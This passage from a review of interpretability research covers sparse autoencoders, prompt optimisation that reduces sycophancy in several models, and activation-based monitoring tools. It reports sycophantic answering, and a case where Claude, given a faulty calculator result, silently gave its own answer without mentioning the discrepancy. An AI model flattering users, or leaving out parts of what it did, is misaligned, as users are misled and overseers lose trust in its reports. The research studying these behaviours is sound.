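where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one prompt activates both latents at 10 and another activates only the first, at 8. With μ = 0.5, the first prompt scores 5 and the second 8, so the search prefers the prompt that separates them.

Optimising an input in this way is better for refuting an explanation than for confirming it. If the search succeeds, it shows that the latent can be active without the competing feature, but if it fails we learn much less, because it may have got stuck. Similarly, one strongly activating input that doesn't fit a label shows that the label is incomplete, but failing to find one doesn't show that the label is right.

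### Using optimised prompts to change behaviour

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, used EPO to find prompts that change how a model behaves. They wanted to reduce sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong), false answers, and a preference for short-term rewards. The search looks for a prompt that moves the model's activations away from a direction v associated with the unwanted behaviour. It maximises

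f(t) = −e(t) · v / ‖e(t)‖

minus EPO's fluency penalty, where e(t) is the activation vector at the last token. During the search, the program adds each candidate prompt to a changing set of questions from the task, so that the result works in many contexts.

The two versions differ in how they define v. RESGA sets v to the average activation on examples that show the behaviour minus the average on examples that don't. SAEGA finds the 20 latents whose average activations differ most between the two sets, and sets v to the sum of their encoder rows, each weighted by that latent's difference. Both ran for 1,000 rounds with 100 eight-token prompts at a time. The table gives the share of questions on which each model preferred the sycophantic answer.

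| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Handwritten instruction | 70.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| GCG, targeting the model's answers | 55.8% | 73.5% | 58.7% |
| RESGA | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| SAEGA | 49.8% | 50.0% | 70.7% |

The improvement on sycophancy in the paper's abstract, from 79.24% to 49.90%, is the average for Llama and Qwen only. With Gemma included, SAEGA lowers the average from 80.2% to 56.8%. Across all three behaviours and models, the average error was 45.8% for RESGA and 46.4% for SAEGA, so using latents to define the direction gave no overall advantage. The direction did matter, because sycophancy stayed between 74% and 85% when Saini and colleagues replaced it with a random one.

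Saini and colleagues treat 50% as perfect neutrality, but a model that picked answers at random would also score 50%. Some of the prompts seem to work because of how the answers are labelled. The sycophantic answer often had the label "(A)", and some prompts, particularly from RESGA, contained the letter "b", which makes the model more likely to answer "B". SAEGA's prompts more often raised the probability of words such as "However" and "But", which looks more like a real change in how the model responds to the user.

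The experiment also shows that an effective prompt may explain little. One RESGA prompt against sycophancy in Llama was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," and nobody could infer from it what the direction represents. Starting from a relevant sentence gave more readable results. "Let's think critically and disagree if necessary." became "think twice and ask if necessary. Yet", and the error fell from 69.2% to 56.3%. A prompt used for control only has to work on new questions, but using it as an explanation would also require finding out which of its tokens matter and why.

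### Where SAEs stand at the end of 2026

Large laboratories have moved away from trying to break a whole model down into understandable parts, the goal that made SAEs prominent. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of problems where it could measure practical progress. The same series of updates includes a post on negative results for SAEs in practical tasks.

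Anthropic, whose researchers produced much of the early work on SAEs, described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now puts more weight on work likely to help AI safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less, and another is the growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving workable. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

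SAEs are still useful for checking other methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculator that wrongly returned 492 for a sum that equals 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer beforehand. To check this, the researchers traced the causal influence of SAE latents on the answer, which they could not do with the NLA's text alone. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active before Claude used the calculator, and it outweighed a latent for numbers ending in 92.

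Other researchers question whether SAEs are needed, because neurons may be easier to understand than the early comparisons suggested. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata studies Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model than those in the early studies. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary, and the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. Some neurons seemed to have unrelated jobs because only the preceding text was considered. For example, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases it was active because "boat" was about to come next.

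In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on practical tasks in open models. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Although they didn't use an SAE, Shone and Dunlap still relied on finding the passages that activated each neuron most, along with J-lens readouts and automated descriptions, to choose the neurons.
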